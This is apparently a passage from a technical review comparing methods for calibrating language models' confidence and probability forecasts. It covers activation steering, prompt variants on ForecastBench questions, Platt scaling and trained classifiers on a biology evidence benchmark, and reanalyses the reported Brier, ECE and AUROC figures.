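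The study does not report how well the probe alone ranks the test answers. This is the most important missing comparison, because editing requires access to the activations, and anyone with that access could use the probe's score as the confidence instead. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the probe alone did at least as well as the Qwen model trained on it. The same may be true here, in which case editing would change the confidence the model writes without making it more informative than the probe's score.

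The edit can also do harm. When Li and colleagues applied their method at a token where the probe was weaker, Qwen's ECE barely changed, from 0.219 to 0.227, but its AUROC fell from 0.665 to 0.382, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Applying one correction to every question

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the conversation with the right one, and asked for its confidence again. Its confidence often fell. They traced this change to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, and edited the ten most influential.

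The main edit, called steering, multiplies a fixed set of numbers by a strength that is the same for every question, then subtracts the result from each component's output. Another edit, mean ablation, replaces each output with an average. Neither edit uses an estimate of whether the current answer is right.

The components also don't seem to track correctness. In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong one lowered the internal preference for high confidence by 7.7 points, almost as much as replacing it with the right answer did (8.5). This looks like another case of the "ownership bias" that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues described.

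Steering lowered ECE substantially, but ordinary formulas often did better. The table gives the ECE for each comparison in the study.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQ-open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.088 |
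| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQ-open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.103 |

Platt scaling beat steering every time, even though the comparison favoured steering. The researchers fitted the formulas on half of the answers and tested them on the other half, but they chose the best steering strength using the same answers they tested it on. Zhao and colleagues say they wanted to establish the cause of overconfidence, not to outperform existing corrections.

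They report no AUROC or resolution, but their Brier scores can be compared with those from always stating the model's accuracy. For Qwen, the best steered scores were 0.130 on PopQA, 0.159 on NQ-open and 0.263 on MMLU, against about 0.141, 0.165 and 0.234 for the constant forecast. Steered confidence was therefore slightly better on PopQA and NQ-open and worse on MMLU. It carried some information about individual answers, with a resolution of at least about 0.02 on PopQA, but the original confidence may have carried just as much.

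Stronger steering seems to have removed information from Llama's confidence on PopQA. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the Brier score's uncertainty term can't have changed, and the rise must come from higher reliability error or lower resolution. Reliability error was at least 0.063², or 0.004, at the lower strength. At the higher strength, it was at most 0.020 times the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. If no gap exceeded 50 points, that is at most 0.010, so reliability error rose by at most 0.006 and resolution must have fallen by at least 0.009.

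## Forecasting experiments that compare the methods

In a forecasting test, a prompt can change the forecast but not the event, so the base rate and the uncertainty term stay the same unless refusals change which events are scored. An intervention therefore can't improve the Brier score by improving the answers, the way interventions did in several of the question-answering experiments.

Forecasts also make it easy to see whether an intervention made a model bolder or more cautious, because 50% is the most cautious forecast for any yes-or-no event. However, discrimination in forecasting means separating events that happen from events that don't, and a model could be good at that without being able to spot its own wrong answers.

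### Thirty-eight prompts on the same questions

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). They used 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, on subjects such as conflict, economics and weather. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

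The control prompt asked only for a probability, and the other 37 added to it or reworded it. The self-critique prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning, look for errors or omissions, and correct them. The premortem prompt asked it to imagine each outcome, the event happening and not happening, and explain how it came about. Another warned the model against overconfidence.

The researchers compared each forecast with the same model's control forecast on the same question. The table gives the results for the control and ten of the other prompts. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

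| Prompt | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | 13.4 points | – |
| Warning against anchoring | 44.1% | 11.9 | +0.001 |
| Warning against overconfidence | 45.8% | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many…?" | 42.7% | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Premortem | 46.9% | 15.4 | −0.008 |
| Start from the historical base rate | 42.8% | 15.9 | −0.011 |
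| Tip for extreme forecasts | 45.8% | 16.0 | +0.006 |
| Self-critique | 42.9% | 16.5 | −0.004 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 43.5% | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Propose five answers, then choose | 47.0% | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | 19.9 | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only the last two prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler test, which treated the four models' forecasts of the same event as independent, also found three prompts that helped. Two of them asked about the frequency of similar events, and the third asked for a general principle to guide the reasoning.

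Self-critique and the premortem both made forecasts less cautious by moving them further from 50%, while the warning against overconfidence barely changed them. The control forecasts were already cautious, so these prompts had little extreme confidence to reduce. The results therefore don't show how the same prompts would affect a model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer.

The tipping prompt included a promise of $100 for a forecast of 0 or 100%, and less the closer the forecast was to 50%. Forecasting 0 or 100% every time would have maximized the tip, but the forecasts' average distance from 50% grew by only 2.6 points.

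### What the bolder forecasts contained

Schoenegger and colleagues did not decompose the Brier scores, but their averages allow a rough check. Let d be a forecast's distance from 50%. Its squared error is (0.5 − d)² if it leans the right way and (0.5 + d)² if it leans the wrong way. Expanding the squares and averaging gives

Brier score = 0.25 + average d² − average lean

where a forecast's lean is d if it is on the right side of 50% and −d if it is on the wrong side. The mean and standard deviation of a prompt's forecasts determine the average d², so the change in the Brier score reveals the change in lean.

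For the Bayesian reasoning prompt, the average d² rose by 0.027, from 0.036 to 0.063. This is about equal to the increase in the Brier score, so the average lean hardly changed. The prompt moved forecasts 6.5 points further from 50%, but about as much in the wrong direction as in the right one. The control forecasts already leaned the right way on average, so using a formula to move them further from 50% would probably have increased the lean. The prompt therefore probably worsened discrimination as well as making the forecasts too extreme.

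Self-critique looks better on this measure. The average d² rose by 0.018 while the Brier score fell by 0.004, which implies that the lean grew by about 2.2 points as the distance grew by 3.1. Better discrimination would produce this pattern. But the Brier changes have standard errors of about 0.0055, so the true effect of self-critique on the Brier score could be anything from an improvement of 0.015 to a worsening of 0.007.

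A general drop in the forecasts may explain part of the gains. Of the 16 prompts that lowered the average forecast, 12 had a better estimated Brier score than the control, compared with only 7 of the 18 that raised it. Forecasting questions are often about dramatic, unlikely events, such as whether Ukraine would regain Crimea by the end of 2024. If fewer than about 40% of the 100 events happened, lowering every forecast by a few points would have improved the score without any knowledge of individual questions. The study does not report what share of the events happened, so this is a guess, but it fits the results for the two prompts with frequency questions, which had among the lowest average forecasts and the best scores.

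In a follow-up, the researchers tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the most promising instructions from the original experiment, and others came from published forecasting systems or the automatic prompt writers of OpenAI and Anthropic. Reusing the questions favoured the combined prompts, because the researchers had chosen their parts for doing well on those questions. Even so, no prompt was significantly better than the control. One prompt from expert human forecasters, with instructions to work through conditional odds, was significantly worse, by 0.023.

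### Prompts and formulas on newer models

Later prompting experiments suggest the same conclusion, though none repeats the full comparison. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Prompting the models to consider relevant literature as a reference class did not systematically improve accuracy, and neither did prompting them to consider a mixture of scenarios. However, the models predicted effect sizes rather than probabilities, so the results don't show whether the prompts affected calibration.

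*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find better prompts, but the choice of prompt barely affected performance. It also trained models on resolved questions, letting them look up old versions of Wikipedia pages. These models ended up predicting 50% for every question, which the paper attributes to the noise in single outcomes.

Formulas improve forecasts more than prompts do, but they don't always make forecasts more cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages several forecasts of each event and then applies Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds an intercept. The scaling moved forecasts away from 50% and improved the Brier score most for forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, which had been too cautious.

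In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.129 and ECE from 0.104 to 0.034, while AUROC stayed at 0.723. A trained calibrator, which also learned from human forecasts, reached a Brier score of 0.125 and an AUROC of 0.742. Platt scaling alone produced about four fifths of the trained calibrator's improvement in Brier score.

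Formulas improve forecasts less when the starting forecasts are better calibrated. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tests several corrections on a GPT-5.1 system that searches the news. The system's initial Brier score on recent ForecastBench questions was 0.152.

| Correction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 1.7% worse |
| Shrinkage | 0.9% better |
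| Average of ten runs | 6.6% better |
| Trained model, without the written reasoning | 2.7% better |
| Trained model, with the written reasoning | 9.3% better |

The trained model read the system's forecasts for a group of related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%, and revised them together. Most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers withheld the reasoning behind the forecasts. This suggests that the improvement depended on information in the reasoning that the probabilities did not contain, although the study reports no AUROC or resolution.

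### Three interventions on one biology task

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on the same task: a prompt, a formula and training. It is the most direct test of the question in this field because it measured calibration and discrimination separately.

The benchmark covers three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each item contains a hypothesis and the results of 2 to 16 other experiments. The model outputs the probability that a further experiment, whose result is withheld, will support the hypothesis.

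One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of a gene in a line of bowel cancer cells. The evidence included two experiments in which the drug had raised the gene's activity in other cancer cells. One trained model gave the hypothesis a 20% chance, and the hidden experiment contradicted the hypothesis.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3-30B on 2,000 items from each of three areas. They also trained three versions of Qwen3 on 32,000 items per area. Two were trained with a reward based on the Brier score to state a probability, one immediately and the other after reasoning. The third was a classifier that output a single number instead of text and was trained to minimise the logarithmic score. The table shows results averaged over the three areas.

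| Model | Brier score | Reliability error | Resolution | AUROC | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.752 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.737 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3, untrained, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.661 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, trained, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.002 | 0.058 | 0.773 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3, trained, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.733 | 0.206 |
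| Qwen3, trained classifier | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.820 | 0.171 |
| Constant forecast of 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Opus and GPT ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their probabilities were too low on average. Both had worse Brier scores than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, and the 95% intervals for their scores lie entirely above that value. Igoe and colleagues call the low probabilities underconfidence, but this differs from the pattern in the 38-prompt study, where the models' forecasts stayed close to 50%.

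Telling the models in the prompt to start from a prior of 50% modestly improved calibration but worsened discrimination. A perfect Bayesian reasoner who changed the prior this way would add the same amount to the log-odds of every forecast, which would leave the forecasts in the same order. The models evidently did something else. They may have taken the instruction to mean that every hypothesis is equally plausible before the evidence, and so ignored useful background knowledge about particular genes and drugs. The study does not test this explanation.

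Platt scaling lowered Opus's Brier score by 0.077 and left its AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.751. The researchers split the items in each area into two halves, fitted a formula on each half and applied it to the other, so they never used an item's outcome to correct its own forecast. AUROC changed slightly because the two halves had slightly different formulas.

The trained classifier had better calibration and discrimination than the untrained Qwen3. Reliability error fell by 0.102 and resolution rose by 0.054, so about two thirds of the improvement in the Brier score came from calibration and one third from discrimination. AUROC rose within each area, and the classifier clearly beat the untrained model after Platt scaling. The result therefore passes all four checks for an intervention study.

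Scaling every model also gives a fairer comparison between the trained models and the larger ones. The version trained to state a probability without reasoning beat Opus by 0.084 before scaling but by only 0.008 afterwards, so about 90% of its lead came from better calibration. The classifier kept a lead of 0.029, which matches its advantage in resolution. The trained version that reasoned first discriminated no better than GPT-5.6-Sol.

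Models that were well calibrated over the whole test could still respond incorrectly to individual new results. When Igoe and colleagues revealed the evidence one experiment at a time, the classifier changed its log-odds about 2.4 times as much as the outcomes justified. The version trained to state a probability without reasoning came closest to changing by the right amount, although its AUROC was lower.

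The researchers also used the classifier to choose which experiment to look at next, by calculating how much each result was likely to reduce the classifier's uncertainty. These experiments yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model's choices. However, the researchers measured that information with the same classifier, which favours choices based on its own forecasts. When they instead tracked belief in the correct conclusion, the advantage over Opus was slight.

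### Moving to a new area of biology

The researchers checked what the classifier had learned by training it on two areas and testing it on the third. The table compares, in order, the untrained model, the classifier trained on two areas and the classifier trained on all three.

| Area left out | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and gene activity | 0.128 → 0.021 → 0.004 | 0.015 → 0.018 → 0.047 | 0.363 → 0.254 → 0.206 |
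| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.085 → 0.035 → 0.008 | 0.049 → 0.049 → 0.086 | 0.286 → 0.234 → 0.171 |
| Genetic variants and traits | 0.116 → 0.055 → 0.011 | 0.012 → 0.005 → 0.105 | 0.351 → 0.299 → 0.154 |

Training on the other two areas achieved 58 to 86% of the full improvement in reliability error but almost none of the improvement in resolution, which got slightly worse for genetic variants. In two of the three areas, the classifier trained this way still had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%.

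This suggests that the discrimination came from knowledge of each area rather than from a general skill at weighing evidence. Some of that knowledge may be narrow. For 53% of the test items on genetic variants, the hidden result appeared as evidence in the training or validation data. Removing all such items hardly changed the overall scores, but the researchers did not filter out neighbouring variants, which can carry nearly the same signal. On variants, the classifier gave the correct conclusion an average probability of 73% before it saw any evidence.

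### The effect of a 50:50 test

The calibration may have carried over to new areas simply because Igoe and colleagues made half of the hypotheses true in every area, a possibility they acknowledge. A classifier that learned only to keep its average forecast near 50% would have been better calibrated in any new area of the benchmark.

The balance may also explain why the untrained models did so badly. In the original data, about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant change, and cancer cells need the gene in about 10% of the gene and cell-line pairs. The benchmark raised both shares to 50%, but the standard prompt did not include this information. Raising a base rate from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by nine, so a sensible forecast of 30% under the natural rate becomes 79% in the balanced test. Opus may have been using something like the natural rate. Its average calibration error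 was over 0.30 in both areas but only 0.08 for genetic variants, where the source catalogue consists mostly of positive findings.

The trained models would need the reverse correction on untested hypotheses, as the content-moderation models would on a real platform. If only 10% of the hypotheses were true, a forecast of 80% that is calibrated in the balanced test would need to fall to about 31%. The AUROC would stay the same if the true and false hypotheses were otherwise similar to those in the test, so the gains in discrimination within each area depend less on the 50:50 design than the calibration results do.

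A balanced test also sets an easy standard for the Brier score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models without web access on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where yes and no were not equally common. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast of the base rate scored 0.216. The best model's advantage was 0.033, but it would have been twice as large against a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The smaller of two Qwen2.5 models scored 0.234, which is better than the constant 50% but significantly worse than the base rate.
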